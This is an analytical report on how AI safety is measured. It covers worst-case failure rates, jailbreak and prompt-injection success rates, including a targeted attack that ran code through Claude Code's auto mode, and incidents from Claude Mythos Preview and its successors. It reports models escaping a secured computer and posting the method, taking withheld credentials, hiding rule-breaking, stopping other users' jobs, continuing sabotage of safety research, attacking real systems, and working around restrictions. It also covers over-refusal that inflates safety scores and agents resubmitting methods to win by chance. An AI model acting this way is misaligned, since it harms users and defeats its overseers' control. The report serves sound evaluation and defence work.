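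The veto also depends only on each benchmark's average, so a rare failure within a benchmark can still be too small a change to trigger it. Even if a model answered all 200 questions in a benchmark acceptably, the rule of three would exclude only failure rates above about 1.5%.

The audits come closer to a worst-case test because the judge rates the worst moment of each conversation, but the published figures average those ratings over many conversations. The winning method against prompt injection had a mean rating of 2.1 over 100 three-turn audits. That mean could come from 100 conversations rated about 2, or from 88 rated 1 and 12 rated 10, which would be complete failures. Publishing the distribution of ratings, or the share above some threshold, would distinguish the two cases.

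Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents had nothing to optimise against when a failure was too rare or too new to have a benchmark. They propose developing ways to estimate very low failure rates precisely enough for agents to reduce them.

### A capability check that allows a 10-point loss

Capability scores do not enter the geometric mean. They work as a pass/fail check that can disqualify a method whatever its safety score. A method fails if the 95% confidence interval for the trained model lies entirely below the untrained model's interval on any of the three benchmarks. With standard errors $\text{SE}_0$ and $\text{SE}_1$ for the two models, the drop has to exceed

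$$1.96\,(\text{SE}_0 + \text{SE}_1)$$

The capability benchmarks had 200 or 300 questions each, and Chen and colleagues calculate that a drop usually had to exceed 11 to 13 points before the check caught it. The reported methods for all ten failures passed the check, although they all lost accuracy on IFEval. The methods for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination lost between 9.5 and 12.0 points on it. The method for reward hacking, which had the highest safety score, lost 10.0 points on GSM8K.

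Requiring the intervals not to overlap is also more lenient than the usual test of a difference, which asks whether the drop exceeds

$$1.96\sqrt{\text{SE}_0^2 + \text{SE}_1^2}$$

When the two standard errors are equal, this threshold is lower by a factor of about 1.4. Here it would have been 8 to 9 points, so all five large IFEval losses would probably have counted as significant. Comparing the two models question by question would usually be even more sensitive, since both answered the same questions.

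Anthropic nevertheless states that the agents found fixes "without degrading capabilities". The appendix to the full study states more carefully that the check rules out a collapse in capability but does not certify that capability is unchanged. A loose check is defensible for screening hundreds of methods, because each check has to run in minutes. But a search for the highest safety score will tend to favor methods that lose as much capability as the check permits, so the final ten methods needed a stricter check. The smallest detectable drop is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a loss of 3 points instead of 12 takes 16 times as many questions, or about 3,200.

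### Ten failures in one score

Each main run also scored only one kind of failure, so a method that reduced deception could have made the model more sycophantic without losing any points. Chen and colleagues therefore ran two searches, each a week long, on larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, using audits that rated ten kinds of harm together.

They dropped the strict veto for these searches. The untrained models were already close to the safest rating on most of the ten, and a lack of progress on any one of them would have set the score to zero. If $I$ is the set of harms that a method reduces, the replacement is

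$$S = \frac{|I|}{10}\Big(\prod_{i\in I} c_i\Big)^{1/|I|}$$

A method that closes 40% of the gap on nine harms and worsens the tenth now scores 36%, no matter how much worse the tenth gets. To prevent severe regressions, a separate check rejected any method with a statistically significant regression. It rejected two of the 340 methods scored on GLM and none of the 227 on Qwen. Ratings for harmful uplift, meaning practical help with causing harm, got worse with 135 of the GLM methods and 51 of the Qwen ones. Chen and colleagues describe such regressions as common but shallow, and many may be noise.

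The looser formula made little difference to the leading GLM methods, because nine of the ten best that passed every check reduced all ten harms and would have scored the same under the strict rule. The winner closed 21.6% of the gap by geometric mean, but its progress ranged from 53.7% on sexual content to 9.4% on harmful uplift. Both formulas weight the ten harms equally, so neither penalises a method for improving least on one that could do the most damage.

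A check on excessive refusal had far more effect, because a model can reduce most of these harms by declining to help. On GLM, the highest-scoring method closed 48.0% of the gap, more than twice the winner's figure, but failed this check. Its mean rating for refusing harmless requests was 1.87 on a scale from 1 to 10, against a limit of 1.024. The winner's mean of 1.047 also exceeded the limit, and it passed only because the lower end of its confidence interval was 1.024.

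## Jailbreak and prompt-injection tests: low average rates and the worst query

Some of Chen and colleagues' agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. People who attack language models can also exploit chance by repeating a request, since a model that refuses it once may comply on a later try. Developers nevertheless often summarise a model's resistance as an average attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that make the model do something it should refuse.

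The attacker may be the user, as in a jailbreak, or a third party who plants a prompt injection in a web page or file that the model reads. In either case, the average success rate is the chance that an attacker succeeds by picking one attack at random from a fixed list and trying it once. Real attackers can choose the attack that works best, repeat it and change it when it fails.

### Choosing and repeating attacks

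If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$ = 1%, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Repetition also shrinks the apparent benefit of a safeguard. A developer could announce a safeguard that halves $p$ from 2% to 1% as 50% fewer successful attacks, but over 100 attempts it lowers the attacker's chance of at least one success only from 87% to 63%.

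| Attempts | Old safeguard | New safeguard | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 50% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 9.6% | 48% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 63.4% | 27% |
| 500 | almost 100% | 99.3% | under 1% |

The new safeguard still doubles the average number of attempts an attacker needs to succeed, from 50 to 100. That helps if each attempt costs money or risks a ban, but it hardly hinders a patient attacker who can automate the attempts for almost nothing.

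The average also doesn't show how success varies between attacks. A mean success rate of 1% over 100 attacks could come from 100 attacks that each work 1% of the time, or from one that always works and 99 that never do. In the second case, an attacker who knows which attack works needs only one attempt, but repeating any of the others never succeeds.

Published results suggest that the success rate of real attacks varies widely. VentureBeat describes prompt-injection results from the documentation of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If each attempt had independently carried that risk, an attacker would have had a more than 99% chance of succeeding within 25 attempts. The actual success rate was 78.6% after 200 attempts, so attacks probably succeeded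 quickly in some scenarios and kept failing in others. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

In a constrained coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. But VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker, which revises its attacks, succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts against the later Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. Unless the newer model was easier to attack, the difference must come from the tests, and a reader who saw only the 0% would have greatly underestimated the risk.

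The attacker's skill matters too. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes figures from its red-teaming competitions in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In one set, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, 2.8% of which broke a model's safeguards. If every participant had sent the same number of messages, each with a 2.8% chance of success, practically everyone would have broken a model at least once. Only 1,179 people (26%) did, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Some of the others probably gave up early, so skill probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, the 2.8% average describes neither the typical participant, who broke no model, nor the successful attackers, who concern developers most.

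### Zero successes in 720 runs

In August 2026, Anthropic published an attack success rate of 0.00% for its coding agent, Claude Code, which can run commands on a user's computer. Claude Code used to ask for permission before running many of them. In auto mode, a classifier instead checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents several tests in support of making this mode the default.

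On average, auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and showed each of them one clearly dangerous command among the usual permission requests. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. The classifier still let through 116 commands (11%), and testers rejected only 6 of those.

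In another test, a classifier improved overall but missed some attacks that its earlier version had caught. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. Across all the attacks, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version also missed 12% of these unseen attacks, nearly a quarter of the new version's misses would be attacks the old one had caught.

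The 0.00% came from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios, which it had withheld from Anthropic, ten times each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as a leak of sensitive data or financial fraud. The test also covered Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
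| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0.00% each |
| Latest Claude models with no permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% |

If the 0.09% covers the same three Claude models, it amounts to 2 successes in 2,160 runs. The models resisted almost every attack without the classifier, which left little room to measure what the classifier added. A safeguard's effect is clearer in the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, where automatic review cut successful attacks by 69%. OpenAI released a new version of that review shortly before Anthropic published its results, so the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol may no longer apply.

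Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. This made them equally new to every model in the table, but also made the test easier for stronger models. Gray Swan reports that in its own prompt-injection competition, attacks that broke weaker models barely worked on stronger ones. An attacker targeting Opus 5 would develop attacks against that model. The day after the result was published, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, asked for more independent confirmation. He accepted that auto mode was better than constant requests for human approval, but doubted that any version could stop certain attacks through malicious software packages.

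### What zero successes can rule out

The rule of three also gives an upper limit on the failure rate. After $n$ independent runs without a success, that limit at 95% confidence is

$$\varepsilon_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The limit depends on how many of Trajectory Labs' runs count as independent.

| What counts as one independent test | $n$ | Highest rate consistent with zero successes |
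|---|---|---|
| Every run | 720 | 0.4% |
| Every scenario | 72 | 4.1% |
| Every run of one particular scenario | 10 | 26% |

If a scenario's attack either always works or never does, running it ten times provides no more information than running it once, and the limit is 4.1%. If chance alone decides each run, all 720 runs count and the limit is 0.4%. The true position is probably somewhere between. When $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, a common approximation for the effective number of runs is

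$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{720}{1+9\rho}$$

A correlation of $\rho = 0.5$ gives 131 effective runs and a limit of 2.3%. Trajectory Labs' result cannot be used to estimate $\rho$, because none of the runs succeeded and so the outcomes did not vary.

The last row of the table concerns an attacker who can choose the scenario. Ten runs of one scenario with no successful attack are consistent with an attack that succeeds a quarter of the time in that scenario. Many scenarios with rates that high would be very unlikely to produce no successes at all, but one or two could.

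These limits are not estimates of the true rate, which may be close to zero. Even so, a clean test gives little assurance against an attacker who can try repeatedly. At a rate of 0.4%, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about a third of the time, and at 4.1% about 98% of the time.

All the calculations assume that the scenarios are a random sample of the attacks that users will face. No number of runs can put an upper bound on the success rate of an attack that the sample could not have included.

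### An attack outside the test set

*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reported an attack of that sort on 26 August 2026, less than three weeks after Anthropic published the 0.00%. Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who writes as wunderwuzzi, tested how the result held up against a targeted attack. He asked Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, to summarise a website he controlled. In 60% to 80% of the runs, the attack ran his code on the user's computer.

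The sample was very small. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports three successes in five runs for the main version of the attack, and three and four in five for two set-ups of another version. For three in five, the exact 95% interval for the true rate is 15% to 95%. The true rate is very unlikely to be as low as 0.4% or 4.1%, the limits for all 720 runs and for the 72 scenarios. If it were 4%, the chance of three or more successes in five runs would be less than one in a thousand. However, Rehberger designed his attack to work, so his figure does not estimate how often attacks in general succeed.

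The two results are consistent because the 72 scenarios did not include this attack. Willison (2026) later agreed with a reader that it was not a classic prompt injection, since the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. Under that definition, the attack success rate for prompt injection could be close to zero while visiting a hostile website still led to the harm users fear. The average therefore depends partly on how the attack is defined, which can matter more than the number of runs.

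In a few runs, the model detected a problem and issued a clean-up command to stop the harmful program, but auto mode blocked the command. A success rate counts such a run the same as any other successful attack, although it is worse for the user because the safeguard prolonged the damage.

According to Crosley, Anthropic did not treat the report as a vulnerability. It described auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and said that real protection comes from isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and restricting its network access. wunderwuzzi considers this hard to reconcile with the publicity for the 0.00% figure. Crosley finds the position sound but thinks the number should never have been marketed as a property of the product. Near the end of its long original announcement, Anthropic does say that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommends human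 review of high-stakes changes.

Releases in the following days narrowed what auto mode approves by itself, but the release notes do not indicate whether the changes would have stopped this attack. In late October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on the same subscription plans, so even an unchanged failure rate would affect more people.

Manual approval is still no safer. Users approve 97% of permission requests, and in the study with paid testers the classifier caught over six times as many dangerous commands as people did. The average is the right figure for choosing between these two forms of review, but the wrong one for deciding whether an agent can work on untrusted material without isolation, because a single successful attack can expose everything the agent can reach.

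### What public safeguard scores measure

Several organisations now publish scores that compare models from different developers. Gray Swan's tracker gives the chance that a jailbreak succeeds on one attempt. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, estimates the cost of finding a reliable jailbreak (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones.

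| Publisher | What the score measures | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Chance of a break within one attempt | Requests about chemical weapons: 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon (November 2026) |
| FAR.AI | Cost of finding an attack that works on more than three quarters of a domain's harmful requests | $58 for Grok 4.5, over $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) |
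| Artificial Analysis | Weighted mean of refusal and compliance over five evaluations | A ranking of 56 models (December 2026) |

A one-attempt rate is easy to understand and compare, but readers must convert it to judge the risk from repeated attacks. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 49 attempts for a 50% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse, and about 12 for Gemini 4 Neon's. The results for Opus 4.6 suggest that this conversion can be very inaccurate when some requests succeed easily and others hardly ever do.

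On Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder. If the attempts were independent, the rate would have fallen from 0.38% to 0.13% for one attempt, or from 53% to 24% for 200. A developer could therefore report the same improvement as a quarter of a percentage point or almost 30 points, so readers can interpret the figure only if the number of attempts is published.

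FAR.AI's measure most closely matches an attacker who can choose prompts and keep trying. Its researchers broke known jailbreaks down into building blocks, combined them automatically and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyber attacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 each cost less than $300 to break. Finding a universal jailbreak against Grok 4.5 for cyber attacks alone cost $24.

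The expected cost of a first successful attack also shows the benefit of a safeguard that slows attacks without preventing them. Halving the success rate of each attempt roughly doubles this cost, even when repeated attempts are almost certain to succeed eventually.

The estimate of over $14,000 for the two strongest models is a lower bound because the search found nothing, so it has the same weakness as zero successes in 720 runs. It covers only attacks that FAR.AI's tools could build, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* states that it does not certify a model as secure. The costs also assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, expert knowledge raised the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

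The three-quarters threshold would also miss an attack that always worked on one exceptionally dangerous request but rarely on any other. Such an attack would not count as a universal jailbreak, but it would be enough for someone who wanted help with only that request.

FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others, so the public's safety depends largely on the least protected models available. On that view, an average over the four models would be meaningless. But the least protected model may also be less capable, and so less useful to the attacker. Comparing costs alone does not settle this, because it does not measure how much harm the answers would enable.

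Artificial Analysis's Safety Index combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones on related subjects, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate. The index gives more weight to refusals. Four of its five evaluations are public, and the fifth tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques.

In any such combination, one component can make up for the other. Suppose refusals have a weight of 75% in an arithmetic mean. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 90% of harmless ones scores 96.75. A model that refuses 97% and answers 96% gets the same score, although it gives harmful answers three times as often. The Index is useful for someone choosing a general-purpose assistant, who has to consider both kinds of error. A reader worried about misuse should look at the refusal rate, which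 Artificial Analysis also publishes, and at the adversarial evaluation by itself.

The Index focuses on harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves malicious tool calls, disclosure of personal data and several other risks to later versions. It therefore provides little evidence about the danger a hostile website poses to a coding agent.

Reporting attack success rates by type of attack would expose some of these differences without a new test. Cisco (2026) proposes that developers publish the rates for each family of attack strategies with every release and manually review any model whose rates differ by more than 15 percentage points between test regimes. The published rates would still leave out attacks from families that nobody has listed, as with the overlooked patient groups in the chest X-rays.

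### Forecasting the worst query from a small test

The scores above describe attacks already tried. A typical evaluation contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, February 2025) proposes a way to predict failures that have not yet appeared.

Their method measures how likely a query is to cause a failure, rather than only whether it caused one. The elicitation probability $p(x)$ of a query $x$ is the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that produces no unwanted behaviour in ten tries may have an elicitation probability of zero, but it may also have one of 1%, which would produce the behaviour about ten times in every thousand tries.

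For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful text. This calculation takes a single run and can detect extremely small probabilities, but it misses harmful answers with other wording. Sampling many answers and counting the harmful ones is more realistic but takes much more computation. Angell and colleagues' test, for example, required more than three million answers for each model.

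The next step concerns the most dangerous queries. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds:

$$\Pr\big[p(x) \ge Q(n)\big] = \frac{1}{n}$$

$Q(n)$ is then a reasonable forecast for the worst of $n$ queries. An evaluation with 1,000 queries can estimate $Q(100)$ directly, but it can estimate $Q(100{,}000)$ only if the extreme values follow a pattern.

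To find that pattern, Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score,

$$\psi(x) = -\ln\!\big(-\ln p(x)\big)$$

which rises with $p$ and spreads out the tiny values. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and minimums, shows that the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three shapes. One of them is the Gumbel distribution. If the scores have a Gumbel tail, the share $S(\psi)$ of queries that score above $\psi$ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale once $\psi$ is high enough:

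$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

The slope $a$ is negative, since fewer queries reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. With 1,000 queries, these ten extend from about the top 1% to the top 0.1%. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ extends the line to a larger number of queries:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a} \qquad\qquad Q(n) = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

Under the formula, each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies the logarithm of $Q(n)$ by the same factor. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$, so the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, it will shrink to 2.67 for one query in 10,000 and to 1.78 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then succeed about once in 60 tries, compared with about once in 10,000 for the worst query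 in the evaluation.

The same tail also yields the probability that at least one of $n$ queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each of them once:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-p(x_i)\big)$$

This is the formula for repeated attempts, with a separate probability for each query. The probability it gives can approach 1 even if no single query is likely to succeed.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make 10 chemical and 9 biological substances. For each substance, another model wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the prediction with the actual maximum. They did this for two Claude models and their versions from before safety training.

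A log-normal method, used for comparison, makes its forecasts by fitting a bell curve to the scores of all the queries. Thousands of ordinary queries therefore determine the forecast for the few extreme ones.

| Forecasts of the worst query | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The log-normal method's forecasts were too low in nearly three quarters of cases, and its underestimates tended to be larger than those of the Gumbel-tail method. Both methods started from the same queries, so this is the clearest evidence among these tests that typical behaviour is a poor guide to the worst case. The Gumbel-tail method tended to overestimate, which is the safer error for a developer, but about a third of its forecasts were still too low.

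An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, so single forecasts need wide margins. But overall, 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value, as did 86% of those from 900 queries to 90,000. In a smaller, more realistic test that counted useful instructions in Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers, the method was right in 75% of cases about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. It also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about harmful actions an AI might take without an attacker's prompting, although a model's answers may not match what it would do.

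The method has several limitations. The ten highest scores vary by chance from one evaluation set to another, and a change in one of them can considerably change the line fitted through them. A small evaluation may also contain no queries from the true extreme tail. The largest deployments in the tests were at most about a thousand times the size of the evaluations, so forecasts for billions of queries would extend the line much further than anyone has checked.

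The most important assumption is that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues account for a larger number of queries, but not for a change in the kind of query, and they point out that attackers may adapt to a model and users may find new uses for it. They suggest repeating the forecast on live traffic, which would help with gradual changes but much less with an attacker who prepares a new attack elsewhere and uses it once.

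The test of Claude Code could not have supported such a forecast, because ten runs per scenario are too few to measure small probabilities. An attack that works 1% of the time would fail in all ten runs about 90% of the time. With no successes, every estimated probability is zero, so the score $\psi$ has no finite value and there is no tail to fit. In their sampling tests, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 answers per query, and 500 when successes were scarce. If Trajectory Labs had run each of its 72 scenarios that many times, the results might have shown which scenarios came closest to success and how the risk would grow over thousands of similar attacks. But the results would not have predicted Rehberger's attack, which did not resemble any of the scenarios.

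## Claude Mythos Preview: fewer bad actions and a higher assessed risk

An AI agent can also do serious damage without an attacker, while carrying out an ordinary request from its user. Anthropic weighed this risk in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organisations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos Preview was by a significant margin the best aligned of the company's released models on essentially every measure, but it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk.

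Anthropic explains this by comparing the model to a mountain guide. An experienced guide is more careful than a novice but may still put clients in greater danger, because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs in more remote places.

### Exposure, failure rate and severity

The comparison amounts to a product of three quantities:

$$\text{risk} = \text{exposure} \times \text{failure rate} \times \text{severity}$$

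Here the failure rate is the share of occasions on which the model fails, and severity is averaged over those failures. A lower failure rate reduces the risk only if exposure times severity rises by a smaller factor than the failure rate falls.

Anthropic gives three reasons why greater capability raises the risk. A more capable model can do more harm when it acts wrongly. It often completes tasks in ways that users find hard to follow, so they may take longer to notice a mistake. Because it fails less often, users also give it more access and check it less. Anthropic's own staff, for example, used Mythos Preview more broadly and with less supervision than earlier models because it had proved so reliable.

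The most striking fall in a failure rate comes from a test of destructive actions. *Section 4a*, part of an unofficial online summary of the system card, gives the rate as 25% for Claude Opus 4.5, released two generations earlier, and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. A 31-fold rise in the product of exposure and severity would cancel this 31-fold fall. The calculation below is only an illustration, because it combines these rates with invented figures for exposure and severity.

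| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Occasions on which the model could fail | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Failure rate | 25% | 0.8% |
| Failures | 250 | 40 |
| Average damage per failure | 1 hour of repairs | 6.25 hours of repairs |
| Total damage | 250 hours | 250 hours |

The immediate predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had a rate of 8.2%. The rate fell about tenfold from there, and a combined tenfold rise in exposure and severity would cancel that fall. Anthropic doesn't quantify either factor in its explanation, so readers have to treat its conclusion that the risk rose as a judgement.

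Severity is itself an average in this formula, and it can hide a change in the kind of failure. If failures of type $k$ occur at a rate $p_k$ and each does damage $s_k$, then

$$\text{risk} = \text{exposure} \times \sum_k p_k s_k$$

Suppose an older model fails 2,500 times in 10,000 tasks. One failure takes 1,000 hours to repair and the others take one hour each, for a total of 3,499 hours. A newer model fails only 80 times in the same number of tasks, but ten of its failures take 1,000 hours each and the rest take one hour each, for a total of 10,070 hours. The failure rate has fallen by a factor of 31, but the damage has almost tripled.

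### What the test of destructive actions samples

The 0.8% combines two kinds of failure. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview took a destructive action 0.3% of the time and was "ineffective" another 0.5% of the time, meaning that it gave up without looking properly for a safe solution. *Section 4a* describes 0.8% as the total in its note on the chart, but its main text and a companion page, *Overview*, present it as the rate of destructive actions. That rate fell 83-fold if all of Opus 4.5's failures were destructive, but less than 31-fold if fewer than 37.5% of them were.

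In each scenario, the model is partway through a task that is hard to finish without side effects. It is short of time and has no human to consult. Another AI model simulates the computer system's responses, so nothing real can break. To pass, the model has to investigate the problem and take careful steps towards solving it without doing anything destructive or highly risky.

The test therefore concentrates on situations that invite destructive behaviour. If one real task in 1,000 resembled them, a rate of 0.3% would mean three destructive actions per million tasks. The real rate could be higher, because a simulated scenario may lack whatever makes a model go wrong during hours of work on a networked computer. Anthropic's description gives no number of trials, so readers can't tell whether 0.3% means three failures in 1,000 or 30 in 10,000. The rate would also count a deleted file and a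 disabled service equally, as one failure each.

In a second test, Anthropic took real internal coding sessions in which a model had acted destructively, cut them off just before that action and let Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each choose the next step. In sessions originally run by Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview acted destructively about 15% of the time and Opus 4.6 between 40% and 48%, according to the chart readings in *Section 4a*. That is roughly a threefold reduction, compared with tenfold in the simulated test. These sessions put Opus 4.6 at a disadvantage, because Anthropic selected them for its failures. But Mythos Preview also did better in sessions where versions of Mythos Preview had failed. There is therefore good evidence that Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the sample, as Anthropic warns.

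In one external test, Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6. The testers gave each model the record of a research project in which the model had already begun to undermine AI safety research, and measured how often it continued. An early version of Mythos Preview continued in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview never undermined the research when the sabotage had not already begun. The testers note that this situation may be rare in real use, since the model would first have to start the sabotage itself.

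Anthropic also published a chart that plots individual audit conversations, instead of averaging them, by how recklessly and how deceptively the model behaved. A destructive action that the model failed to disclose would appear as a separate point in one corner, and the final version of Mythos Preview has no points there.

### Rates in everyday use

Anthropic also monitors its employees' use of the model automatically, which provides rates from real work.

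| Behaviour | Rate reported by Anthropic | Found in the final version |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to get around restrictions | Under 0.01% of completions | Yes, less often |
| Unauthorised transfer of data | Under 0.0002% of completions | Yes |
| Clearly dishonest behaviour | Under 0.0002% of completions | No clear case |
| Clear cover-ups | Under one in a million coding transcripts | No clear case |

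A completion is a single output from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds while working on one task. If each completion had a 0.01% chance of containing an attempt to get around a restriction, a session of 100 completions would have about a 1% chance of containing one. A company running 10,000 such sessions a day could expect about 100 attempts daily. Rates per completion, per transcript and per interaction are also hard to compare. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic puts cover-ups at under 0.001% of interactions, which is ten times the limit in the table but in a different unit.

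These rates include only what the monitoring found. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion to the system card, describes two incidents in which Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage of the monitoring flagged both, but the second stage did not pass them on to a human reviewer, probably because it prioritised other kinds of risk. The rates may therefore omit accidents that did more damage than some of the behaviour the monitoring was designed to catch.

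### The serious incidents and the versions behind them

Anthropic opens the card's alignment assessment with the worst incidents and gives most of the rates afterwards. In one incident, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, and it stopped similar jobs for every user despite a specific warning to be careful. In others, it published internal material against a user's wishes, obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, or broke a rule and then concealed it. In another, a simulated user told the model to try to escape from a secured computer. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

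Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. Nearly all of them, including all the most severe, involved earlier versions of Mythos Preview, which many employees and some outside testers had used. Anthropic then added training exercises that penalised such behaviour. It reports no equally severe case with the final version, although that version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake.

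Without the label on each incident, a reader could attribute it to the model that Anthropic's partners received. The labels do not show how much safer that model is. Employees first got wide access to Mythos Preview on 24 February, and Anthropic published the card on 7 April, so the final version had been in use for only part of those six weeks. The absence of severe incidents can rule out only rates that are high relative to the number of sessions.

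Anthropic attributes the larger number of incidents with Mythos Preview mainly to wider use and, to a lesser extent, to somewhat worse behaviour in the earlier versions. The first explanation is the most direct evidence in the card that wider use offset a lower failure rate. Anthropic also states that even the earlier versions were less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6, which fits the second explanation only if "worse" means worse than the final version.

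Before allowing employees to use the model as an agent, Anthropic tested it for 24 hours for signs of misalignment, but caught none of the most concerning behaviour. Its later review found that automated tests imitate very long sessions poorly, that rare behaviour takes many transcripts to find, and that a small group of testers cannot reproduce the variety of real work. Training had given a milder warning sign, as the model got around network restrictions in about 0.01% of episodes to take shortcuts on its tasks, but Anthropic did not know how such behaviour would carry over to real use.

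### What happened after April

In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card for two successors to Mythos Preview, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In tests, Mythos 5 behaved slightly worse than Mythos Preview, about as well as Opus 4.8 and better than all other earlier Claude models. It still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available, so many more people could use a model of this class, although the tests showed no further improvement in its behaviour.

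Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported the next serious incidents on 30 July. Several models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises. A misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the exercises connected to the internet, although the models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation.

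Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned but narrow. The models stayed within the assigned exercise, did not hide their actions, and in some cases tried to stop. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. But the false description of the exercise does not fully explain what happened. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 kept attacking, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

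In April, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as very low, though higher than for earlier models. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised the rating to low and attributed the change to its greater uncertainty after these incidents.

In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which directly reduced exposure. Fortune reported that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police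 marked the tip as spam. Even a model with modest abilities can evidently cause trouble if it has access to a sensitive website.

### Anthropic's case and METR's review

In April, Anthropic argued that Mythos Preview was unlikely to attempt anything that could lead to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or secretly copying itself to an outside computer, and that monitoring would probably reveal a serious attempt. It based the first claim on its monitoring of training, its behavioural tests and, above all, the model's record in real internal use, where recognising a test could not explain its good behaviour. For the second claim, Anthropic relied on the combined effect of its safeguards, most of which it rated individually as only weak or moderate.

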